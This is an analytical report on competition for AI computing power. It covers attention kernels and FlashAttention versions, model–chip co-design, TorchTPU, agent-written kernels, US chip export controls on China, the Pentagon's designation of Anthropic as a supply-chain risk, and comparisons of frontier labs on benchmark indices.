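Tri Dao, then a graduate student at Stanford, and four colleagues published a faster way to compute attention in May 2022. Standard code spent much of its time moving data, because it wrote the attention scores to the GPU's main memory and then read them back to apply the softmax. With 8,192 tokens, a single attention calculation produces 67 million scores, or about 134 megabytes, and a large model does dozens of these calculations in each layer.

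FlashAttention works on small blocks of scores that fit in the fast memory next to the processors, so it never stores the whole table. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a total for the whole row, which isn't available until the last block. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running total, ℓ, and the largest score so far, m, and updates both after each block:

m′ = max(m, largest new score)

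ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) × ℓ + the sum of e^(s − m′) over the new scores s

If a row's scores are 2 and then 5, the total is 1 after the first score and e⁻³ + 1, or about 1.05, after the second, the same as if both were processed together. The kernel scales its unfinished output by the same factor, e⁻³, so the result matches standard attention except for rounding, and developers can use the kernel without changing their models. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, puts the original speedup at two to three times.

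| Version | Paper | Arrival in PyTorch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | March 2023 | 10 months |
| FlashAttention-2 | July 2023 | January 2024 | 6 months |
| FlashAttention-3 | July 2024 | Optional, never the default | |
| FlashAttention-4 | March 2026 | March 2026, optional | Under 3 weeks |

PyTorch added the first version of FlashAttention through a built-in attention function (PyTorch, 2023). The second version made attention in PyTorch about twice as fast as before, according to PyTorch (2024).

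The last delay in the table is misleadingly short. Dao had presented FlashAttention-4 in August 2025, and members of the PyTorch team helped develop it before the paper came out. PyTorch (2026) also warns that the new feature may change. In mid-2026 the PyTorch documentation still gave FlashAttention-2 as the default, and users had to switch on the newer versions. A team that relies on the defaults can therefore fall well behind one whose engineers follow each release, although both have free access to the same code.

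The method has also spread beyond Nvidia's chips. PyPI's *flash attn* page has instructions for running it on AMD chips, and *HiFA4* (2026) adapts it to Huawei's Ascend chips.

Labs don't have to queue for shared software, because one lab's use doesn't reduce the supply for others. A better kernel lets a lab use a larger fraction of a chip's maximum speed. If two labs both go from 30% to 40%, each gets a third more computing power from its chips, so the ratio of their computing power stays the same.

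### Why each new chip needs new code

Nvidia doesn't speed up every part of its chips equally. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, in *FlashAttention-4*, list how much work the B200, a Blackwell chip, can do per clock cycle in each of its processors. It does twice as many multiplications and additions as the older H100, but no more exponentials, which softmax needs. For a block of 128 by 128 scores, with d also equal to 128, the times are:

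| Task | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 2,048 cycles | 1,024 cycles |
| Exponentials | 1,024 cycles | 1,024 cycles |

If a kernel does the multiplications and the exponentials one after the other, the B200 needs 2,048 cycles instead of 3,072, so it is only 1.5 times as fast per cycle. To get the full factor of two, the kernel has to keep both parts of the chip busy all the time. FlashAttention-4 alternates between two blocks, multiplying for one while it computes exponentials for the other. It also computes 10% to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial approximation, which runs on a different part of the chip.

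The result reaches 71% of the B200's theoretical speed. It is up to 1.3 times as fast as the version of cuDNN that Zadouri and colleagues tested, and up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton kernel.

FlashAttention-3 couldn't run on Blackwell because Nvidia had replaced the instructions it used for matrix multiplication. Nvidia added fast attention for Blackwell to cuDNN early on, but cuDNN covers only the common forms of attention. A researcher who wanted to try a new form had to accept PyTorch's slower Triton version or find someone who could write a Blackwell kernel by hand. The PyTorch team found that even on the older Hopper chips, the Triton version had fallen from about 80% of FlashAttention-3's speed to about 60%, which means attention takes about two thirds more chip time than it does with FlashAttention-3.

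The shared tools did catch up. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that engineers at Meta and Colfax Research wrote in an extended version of Triton. By September 2026, it was on average 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 across 24 tests, though 1.5% slower at one common task. But Blackwell systems had been reaching customers since around the end of 2024, so the labs with the best kernel engineers had many months to improve on the public code.

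### What large labs keep to themselves

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI forked PyTorch long ago, meaning it copied the code and has since developed its own version. He said Anthropic and other large labs also rely less on the public versions of these programs because they have forked them or built their own. A lab with a private fork can still copy in public improvements while keeping its own private, so the sharing favors the large labs.

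OpenAI shared Triton, which it developed so that its researchers could write kernels without working directly in CUDA. Although Triton can also produce code for AMD's chips, Huang told the podcast interviewer Patel that Nvidia contributes enormously to it and that its back end, the part that produces code for the chip, contains "huge amounts of Nvidia technology". OpenAI and its competitors can all use Nvidia's contributions.

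The help that Nvidia's engineers give individual labs is harder to share. Patel suggested that big customers write their own kernels to get the last 5% of performance. Huang said Nvidia's tuning improves performance by between 50% and a factor of three. He compared a GPU to a Formula 1 car, which anyone can drive at a hundred miles an hour but few can push to its limit.

Huang's figures can't apply to the best public kernels. FlashAttention-4 already runs at about 70% of its chip's maximum speed, so perfect tuning could make it only about 1.4 times as fast. Code can double in speed only if it runs at less than half of what the chip allows, or if engineers find a way to do less arithmetic or use less precise numbers. Whole models often do run that slowly, because their chips spend much of their time waiting for memory and for each other. Huang may also have been describing the best cases,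 and he has an interest in customers believing that they need Nvidia.

### Models shaped for one kind of chip

Even perfect kernels can't make a model run equally well on every chip. Dylan Patel used DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of openly available models, as an example of co-design, which means shaping a model, its software and its chip to fit one another. DeepSeek's models contain many sub-networks called "experts", and each token uses only a few of them. Patel said DeepSeek sized the experts in its V3 model for Nvidia's Hopper chips, and those in V4 for Blackwell and a Huawei chip. He said TPUs "suck at running DeepSeek", though he considers them excellent chips.

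If an expert uses tables of numbers that are 384 columns wide, a chip that works in blocks of 128 columns fills three blocks completely. A chip that works in blocks of 256 needs two and leaves half of the second empty, which wastes a quarter of the chip's capacity. If the designer had chosen 512 columns, both chips would have been fully used.

The leading American labs have made different choices too. OpenAI's models use a smaller fraction of their experts for each token than Anthropic's do, according to Dylan Patel. He thinks moving to TPUs could be a terrible decision for OpenAI, and so could training on GPUs for Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's reported plan to buy TPUs suggests that switching chips is easier than he believes, or that OpenAI is willing to design some future models differently. Outsiders can't tell which, because none of these companies publishes the designs of its best models.

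A model can also be tied to one generation of a company's chips. Dylan Patel said that Google designed each recent version of Gemini for a particular TPU, and that older TPUs don't run it very well. So a developer that gets new chips later than a rival can't fully make up for the delay by copying the design of the rival's latest model.

Dylan Patel thinks the co-design of models and chips explains much of what people attribute to CUDA. Small companies often build on open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers, which suit Nvidia's chips, so they rent those chips even if they write no CUDA code. LMSYS (2026) offers some evidence that the barrier to using other chips is falling. A JAX version of SGLang, a popular program for running models, can now run DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and several other open models on TPUs, though not necessarily as cheaply as on GPUs.

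### Could an owner play favorites?

CUDA's license gives Nvidia some power, which it has mainly used against competing chips. As of 2024, the license barred users from decompiling the output of Nvidia's tools to run it on another company's hardware. In 2017 Nvidia also changed the license for its gaming GPU software to forbid most use in data centers, which pushed buyers toward more expensive chips. Neither rule singled out a particular AI developer.

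Nvidia could in principle refuse to license the next version of CUDA to a developer it disliked. The developer could keep using the old version on its existing chips, but new GPUs usually need new software. The refusal might even affect a developer that rents its chips from a cloud company, which Nvidia can't easily cut off by refusing to sell it chips. But anyone can download CUDA, so Nvidia would have trouble enforcing the refusal without suing, and every other customer would learn how risky it is to depend on CUDA.

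Google and OpenAI have less power over the programs they started. Open-source licenses let anyone keep using and changing the code, so Google couldn't take JAX away from Anthropic. But Google could stop publishing improvements, or give DeepMind its best TPU kernels before releasing them to customers.

Early access to a chip and its documentation would be a more practical favor, because kernel writers could start sooner. Suppose attention takes up 30 days of a 100-day training run. A lab with a kernel 2.7 times as fast would finish in about 81 days, while a rival with only the Triton version would take 100. But any Nvidia customer can use cuDNN, including the rival. If the favored lab's kernel was 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN's, its lead on a 100-day run would shrink to about 7 days. Nvidia limits how much it can help one lab with better kernels by publishing good ones for everyone.

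Private tuning has no such limit, and outsiders would hardly notice if Nvidia's engineers helped one lab but not its rival. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has refused this help to a leading lab, and it has a commercial reason to help them all, since fast software makes its chips look better than Google's. A general trick its engineers learn at one lab could also end up in cuDNN or Triton and so reach other labs. How often that happens depends on unpublished confidentiality agreements.

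### PyTorch on Google's chips

PyTorch could already run on TPUs through an add-on called PyTorch/XLA, but Google wanted to make switching to TPUs easier. *Google reportedly launches TorchTPU project to boost TPU compatibility with PyTorch* (Chang and Hsiao, 2025) described the new effort that December as a challenge to CUDA's dominance. Google announced TorchTPU in April 2026 and released its code on October 20. Meta helped build it (Simpson, 2026, *Introducing TorchTPU*). Meta uses both Nvidia's and Google's chips, so it benefits if it can switch between them.

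With TorchTPU, a developer can run ordinary PyTorch code on a TPU one operation at a time to find mistakes, then compile it for speed. Google said it had tested the system on up to 8,000 Ironwood TPUs and reached up to 52% of the chips' theoretical speed while training Qwen3-8B, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). That is a good rate for a whole model, but Qwen3-8B is small and doesn't use a mixture-of-experts design, so it is much easier to run efficiently than DeepSeek's models. EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026) reports that, according to Google, some models may need design changes or custom kernels to get the most from a TPU. Amazon opened a public test of similar software for its Trainium chips at the same time.

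In *TorchTPU*, a joint presentation, Meta and Google engineers van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026) say that "mixed fleets are the new standard". Anthropic, for example, already runs on several kinds of chips. TorchTPU might matter more to smaller developers, who can't pay a team to rewrite their software for each kind of chip. If they can switch chips with little effort, a single supplier can do them less harm by refusing to sell or raising its prices.

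### Kernels written by AI

Writing kernels suits AI agents because a computer can check whether a kernel gives the right answer and measure how fast it runs. Huang told Patel that Nvidia already uses "a ton of AI" to create its own kernels.

*AVO* (Chen, Ye et al., 2026) describes an Nvidia experiment in which a general-purpose coding agent, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, spent seven days writing attention kernels for the B200 without human help. It could read Nvidia's programming guides, the source code of FlashAttention-4 and its own earlier attempts. A kernel that gave wrong answers scored zero, and the agent kept a new version only if it was at least as fast as the best so far. It tried more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions.

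The tests used four text lengths, from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, with ten runs of each. For the attention most language models use, in which each token attends only to earlier ones, the final kernel was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. When every token could attend to every other, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long texts and no faster on short ones. The agent then adapted the kernel in only 30 minutes to a variant of attention that saves memory, and the adapted kernel was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN.

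These are small gains over very good code. If attention takes 30% of the time a model needs to process a prompt, a kernel that is 3.5% faster saves about 1% overall. The tests covered only the forward pass, which produces an answer, and not the backward pass, which training also requires. The agent tuned its kernel on the same tests whose results Chen and colleagues reported, so the gains could be smaller in other settings. However, its success with the variant and with two other kinds of kernel suggests that it learned more than how to pass those tests.

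The agent's speed matters more. Experts had spent months on cuDNN's attention kernel and on FlashAttention-4, and the agent outperformed both in a week, using a model that Anthropic has since surpassed. Smaller developers can use the same approach, because the PyTorch team has released KernelAgent, an open system that uses several AI agents to write and improve kernels. If agents can write a good kernel within days of a new chip's release, hand-tuned code will give large labs a much shorter lead, and moving to another supplier's chips will cost less.

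Agents might strengthen the large labs in other ways. A lab can run its newest model on its own private code before anyone else can use that model, and it can afford to run many more agents. The kernels that agents write also depend on what the chip's designer discloses. Nvidia's agent had detailed documentation of Blackwell, and an agent working on a chip with less published documentation would have to learn more by trial and error.

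## Governments that tell suppliers whom to refuse

A developer can rewrite its software to run on another company's chips, but that doesn't help if a government forbids every supplier to serve it. Since 2022 the United States has kept its best AI chips from Chinese developers. In February 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told every company that supplies the military to stop doing business with Anthropic, an American developer. In both cases, the main suppliers wanted to keep selling to the developers.

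### What Chinese developers can't buy

Under the US Commerce Department's controls of October 2022, a company needs a license to export a chip to China if the chip is too powerful. The department measures this by total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, well above the limit of 4,800. But the first version of the rule covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 billion bytes per second or more. Nvidia therefore made the H800, which had slower connections, for Chinese customers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

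In October 2023 the department dropped the test for connections, and Nvidia designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400. The H20 does 15% as much arithmetic as the H100 but reads memory about a fifth faster, so it is much better suited to running models than to training them.

| Date | Change in the rules | What Nvidia could sell in China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on arithmetic and connection speed together | H800 |
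| October 2023 | Limits on arithmetic alone | H20 |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | No H20s until the government relented that summer |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for chips with a TPP below 21,000 | H200, with conditions |

The H200 is a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the government still considered H200 sales case by case in early December 2026. Full-strength Blackwell chips remain off limits.

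The United States has also restricted who can manufacture chips for Chinese companies. In May 2020 it extended its rules to chips made for Huawei in foreign factories that use American equipment, as TSMC's do. A supplier loses little by obeying such an order when capacity is short. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, with about 14% of its revenue, when the rules changed. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020, and its revenue still grew in 2021 because other customers wanted the capacity.

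Chips made by TSMC still reached Huawei despite the cutoff. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found one inside a Huawei AI processor. Officials later told CSIS, a think tank in Washington, that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these chips through other companies. That is enough for about a million of its newer processors, which use two each. In November 2024 TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers. A month later the United States restricted sales of the fast memory that such processors need.

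### The routes that remain

Chinese developers can still get computing power in four main ways. They can buy the chips that the rules allow, rent chips abroad, smuggle in banned ones, or use Chinese-made chips.

Chinese companies have ordered far more of the permitted chips than Nvidia plans to deliver. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* summarizes a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others had ordered $70 billion worth of the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation GPU. At $11,000 each, that is about 6.4 million GPUs. Over the next few months, the companies would reportedly get "some tens of thousands", or roughly 1%; exactly 1% would be about 64,000 GPUs, worth $700 million.

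US law would let Nvidia ship more of these GPUs, so production is limiting shipments. But the orders may exaggerate what Chinese companies need, as orders often do in a shortage. The orders had reportedly doubled from $35 billion, and they equal more than half of Nvidia's worldwide revenue in the quarter ending in October 2026.

Many Chinese developers train their models on chips they rent from cloud companies outside China. Export rules have traditionally covered where a chip goes, not who uses it over the internet, and the US government has tried for years to close this gap. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly set its own limit by telling cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the *Financial Times* account, which cites five people familiar with the matter.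 The rule covers only new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on by word of mouth. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia has 10,000 GPUs and rents 9,000 of them to Chinese customers. If the rule covered all its business, the company would have to cut that number to 4,900, or add about 8,400 GPUs and rent them all to non-Chinese customers. But a cloud company with 100,000 GPUs and no Chinese customers could start renting 49,000 of them to Chinese customers without breaking the rule. The cap would therefore hurt cloud companies that specialize in Chinese customers more than it would hurt Chinese developers with the money and contacts to rent elsewhere.

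The rule also seems to be partly Nvidia's choice and partly the government's. No published law sets a 51% threshold, so the number seems to be Nvidia's, but the company adopted it while Congress was threatening stricter measures. Like the approval rights Nvidia reportedly sought in its AI Compute Partnership, the rule extends Nvidia's influence to chips it has already sold.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Stan reports that in 2026 US prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China. At $50,000 per GPU, including its share of the server, that would be about 50,000 GPUs. Omdia estimates that Google got the same number of H100s from Nvidia in 2023. But smuggled chips cost more and come without Nvidia's support. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips was selling for $2.8 million on the black market by November,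 according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

Huawei's chips are the only one of the four sources that Washington can't cut off directly. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes them without ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which the Dutch government has never let it buy. It has to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and causes more defects. According to a commentary from the think tank CFR, Zhipu, a Chinese developer, trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips, so they are good enough for a large training run. But Huawei makes too few of them. Chris McGuire of CFR, a former US official, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026.

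### How far behind Chinese developers are

The controls are a rough natural experiment in suppliers withholding their best chips from one group of developers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

The difference in computing power looks larger. In Epoch's 2025 data on large computing clusters, the United States had about 75% of the capacity and China about 15%. The data covered only a fraction of the world's clusters and counted chips by location, so China's share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

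If compute were all that mattered, a developer with less of it would reach each level of capability once its own growth had made up the difference:

lag in months = 12 × ln(r) / ln(g)

Here r is the ratio between the leader's compute and the follower's, and g is the factor by which both grow each year. With fivefold growth a year, close to what Epoch has measured for the largest training runs, a fivefold shortfall means a lag of 12 months, and a tenfold shortfall means 17. A seven-month lag corresponds to only a 2.6-fold shortfall. So either the leading Chinese developers have more compute than the national totals suggest, or something else is helping them keep up.

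DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was chips and had never been money. The $70 billion in orders, if even partly real, also suggest that large Chinese companies would buy far more chips if they could. But there are several reasons not to attribute the whole gap to the controls.

First, Chinese developers were already behind when the controls began. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later, and had trained the model behind it on chips that Chinese companies could also have bought. Developers in other countries have trailed without any controls, which shows that access to chips is not enough to put a developer at the frontier. Mistral, the leading French developer, can buy whatever Nvidia sells, but in 2025 its models generally trailed the best Chinese ones.

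China also caused some of the shortage itself. Stan notes that Beijing banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers in 2025 to help domestic suppliers.

Other factors keep the gap smaller than it would be under a complete cutoff. Chinese developers bought H800s and H20s legally for much of the period, and have also used rented and smuggled chips. They can also read American research and train on the answers of American models. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this with Claude. The seven-month lag is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a developer that suddenly lost all its chips. It does suggest that a well-funded developer can stay within a year of the leaders when suppliers withhold only their best products.

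The comparison may also miss recent changes. Epoch could measure only released models, and American companies withhold some of their strongest. The effect of the controls should grow as older stockpiles become obsolete, unless Huawei's production catches up. If Huawei's output keeps shrinking relative to Nvidia's, as McGuire expected, both r and the lag will rise.

### The order against Anthropic

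Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department began over contract terms. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a February 24 meeting at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

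Anthropic didn't agree. On February 27, Hegseth posted on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately.

Taken literally, this would have cut off nearly all of Anthropic's computing power, because Amazon and Google, which provided most of it, are defense contractors. In a Lawfare discussion, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the broadest reading "effectively a death sentence" for this reason. Microsoft and Nvidia also sell to the military. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, pointed out that suppliers would also have had to unwind their investments in Anthropic. It added that the United States treats Chinese developers less harshly, since they can still buy some of Nvidia's chips.

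The suppliers might not have obeyed. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, while Anthropic had promised to spend $30 billion with Microsoft alone. But the military buys much more than cloud computing, and the government can pressure companies in other ways. Nvidia, for example, needs export licenses to sell H200s to China.

The formal designations that followed were much narrower than Hegseth's post. On March 4, the department notified Anthropic that it was acting under two laws. Section 3252 lets it keep a company's products out of national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers a wider set of risks in what the department and its contractors buy. Both laws deal with products going into government systems and don't stop a contractor from selling chips or computing to the excluded company.

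| Action | What it required of a company such as Amazon | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post of February 27 | Stop all business with Anthropic, including supplying it | Unlawful, according to a federal court |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Keep Claude out of national security systems | Unlawful, according to the same court |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Keep Claude out of work for the Defense Department | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

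Google, Amazon and Microsoft, all suppliers to Anthropic, acted on the narrow reading almost at once and told customers that Claude would remain available for work outside defense, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. Lockheed Martin, which makes weapons and doesn't supply Anthropic with computing, instead said it would look to other providers of language models, Fortune (2026) reported. Dear Hueman, citing Reuters, says Amazon and Nvidia belonged to an industry coalition that wrote to Hegseth about the dispute.

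Microsoft went further and filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary halt. Microsoft (2026) argued that contractors would have to spend heavily to remove Claude from products they sold to the military. It also warned that the government might still try to ban commercial dealings with Anthropic, which made any partnership with the company riskier.

There is no public sign that any supplier stopped providing chips or computing to Anthropic. Within three months the company had signed much larger agreements with Google, Broadcom and Amazon, and begun renting GPUs from SpaceX, itself a major military contractor.

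The government soon stopped defending the broadest version of the ban. At a hearing on March 24, its lawyer said Hegseth's post had no legal effect, according to S&P Global. Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction two days later. In August she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and noted that the government had conceded it had no statutory basis for the ban on commercial activity.

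Lin still treated the post as a real order because the department has broad freedom to choose its contractors and could enforce the ban by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. A cloud company that lost a contract this way would have trouble proving why. Lin's ruling forbids the department to carry out the ban, but a supplier worried about future contracts might still hesitate to defend an unpopular customer.

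Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to prevent military uses the company disliked. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v.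 United States Department of War*.

The surviving designation can still affect Anthropic's supply indirectly, because the company pays for chips with what it earns. It told Lin's court that the full set of penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and that worried investors had contacted it. Such doubts are a problem for a developer that relies on credit to get computing. But losing that revenue would have done much less harm than losing Amazon and Google as suppliers.

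The attempt to isolate Anthropic had a weaker legal basis than the controls on China. Congress had given the Commerce Department power over exports, and suppliers complied with the controls even when they objected. Hegseth had no such power over domestic sales. Anthropic could also go to court, and its suppliers had billions of dollars at stake in its survival. If Congress had passed a law allowing the ban, those suppliers would have had much less room to resist, and Anthropic would have lost all of them at once.

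### Deciding who comes first

A government can also let a supplier serve everyone but tell it whom to serve first. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to fill national defense orders before others. In a shortage, a developer with a military contract might in principle get chips ahead of its rivals. There is no public evidence that the government has used the law to reorder Nvidia's queue.

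The best-known proposal to rank buyers of AI chips is the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate included in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025. Before exporting an advanced chip to China or another country under a US arms embargo, a company would have to give American customers the first chance to buy it. The company would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and wasn't offering foreign buyers better terms. Supporters said that American startups and universities were waiting for chips while Nvidia sold to China. Microsoft publicly supported the bill.

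Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the bill would address "a problem that does not exist". Its argument is strongest for products such as workstation GPUs, which generally don't need the advanced packaging and stacked memory that limit production of its best chips. The argument is weaker for the H200, which needs both, because when Nvidia can't fill all its orders, the packaging capacity used for a chip for China could usually have been used for another customer's chip.

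Suppose Nvidia can make 100,000 chips in a quarter. A Chinese company orders 30,000 in January, and American companies order 120,000 in February. If Nvidia filled orders as they came in, the Chinese company would get all 30,000 and the Americans would get 70,000. The GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority, so they would get all 100,000, and the Chinese company would in effect be banned from buying until the shortage ended.

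Such a rule does nothing to limit one American developer's lead over another. In the example, American developers would still be 20,000 chips short, and Nvidia would still decide which of them had to wait. American buyers could also use the rule against foreign rivals. Salop and Scheffman's work on raising rivals' costs suggests that a large cloud company might order more chips than it needs if each extra chip it bought left one fewer for a Chinese competitor.

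Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act from the final defense bill in December 2025, after lobbying by Nvidia and opposition from the White House. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule includes a milder version of the idea. To get a license to sell H200s to China, an exporter must certify that Americans have enough supply and that the sale won't take factory capacity from them. The computing power it ships to China in any one product also can't exceed half of what it ships to American customers.

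By late 2026 Congress was more interested in bans than in priorities. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes several bills that gained support. The Chip Security Act would make companies track advanced processors to prevent smuggling, and the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies lobbied the White House to remove or soften such provisions.

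Faisal reports that on December 3 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills, including the AI Overwatch Act, to this year's defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Nvidia already lacks permission to sell its best Blackwell chips in China, so the AI Overwatch Act would mainly stop the administration from granting that permission.

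## How close the leading developers are, and what explains it

The leading American developers can all buy the best chips. The gap between the top two is much smaller than the average seven-month gap Epoch AI measured between the Chinese and American frontiers. The third American developer is sometimes at least as far behind the leader as the best Chinese developer is.

### Points and months

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Since then the top score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so one point equals about 26 days of progress.

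The table uses Epoch's scores as of September 1, 2026.

| Developer | Best public model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (June) | 162.5 | | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash (August) | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| SpaceX | Grok 4.6 (August) | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 (August) | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

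Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 157.3, just ahead of Google.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on Epoch's index is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The 90% ranges for their best models both run from about 159 to 165. An earlier version of the index had OpenAI ahead by 0.3 points, and Anthropic moved ahead when Epoch recalculated the scores with newer data.

Google's gap is larger, but it may reflect Google's release schedule more than its research. Google's best model on the list comes from its cheaper Flash line, and its newest Pro model dates from February.

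The conversion from points to months is also rough. OpenAI first beat Google's August score in March, a lag of about five months, which is close to the figure in the table. But for open-weight models, which anyone can download, Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be seven months. The top score rose unusually fast between October 2025 and April 2026, at about 21 points a year, so each point represented less time.

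More recent rankings come from an index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In early 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 50 points, Anthropic's 49 and Google's 48, according to The Decoder. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic led every other developer by nearly 5 points. By September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53, with Meta third at 48. Google took first place in late October with Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try. In November, Anthropic was first again, followed by OpenAI and Google. The firm changes its tests from one version of the index to the next, so a gap in January and a gap in September aren't exactly comparable.

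A third measure comes from the Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In its yearly AI Index, Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centered AI, lists the ratings for March 2026: Anthropic 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The ratings work like those in chess. With a difference of d points, the higher-rated model should win a share of the votes equal to

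1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI in the Arena means voters would be expected to prefer its model 53% of the time. Voters could hardly tell the top four developers apart. But OpenAI, fourth in the Arena, led Epoch's index that month, and xAI, second in the Arena, was about six points behind OpenAI on that index. People voting on everyday questions may not notice differences that matter on hard technical work, and those differences probably count for more in a race toward a decisive lead.

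### Who led, and for how long

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models then held the lead through June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. Of those seventeen, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

Many of those changes were one OpenAI model replacing another. In Epoch's September data, the lead passed between companies nine times from March 2023.

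| Developer | Days in first place, March 14, 2023 to September 1, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,020 | 81% |
| Anthropic | 208 | 16% |
| Google | 39 | 3% |

The lead changed hands often, but OpenAI usually held it. Its lead was seldom large after 2023, though it rarely trailed for long. This count treats any increase as a change of leader, including some well within the margin of error.

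The time rivals need to catch up has fallen. Anthropic took almost a year to pass GPT-4 and Google took 14 months, but in 2026 Anthropic passed GPT-5.5 Pro after 47 days. Part of the drop is because developers now release models every month or two. If two equally good companies each release one model a year, six months apart, each will lead for six months at a time. If they each release one every two months, a month apart, each will lead for only one month at a time, even though neither has become better at catching up.

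### Models the public can't use

These figures all count from the day of release, and developers often have a better model before they release it. In spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the ECI for 16 days, until OpenAI released o3 in April. OpenAI had announced o3 the previous December. The released version may have been better than the announced one, but OpenAI was probably ahead for at least some of those 16 days.

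In a similar case, partners in a security program were already using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws when Anthropic announced it in April 2026 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The first public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, came out in June.

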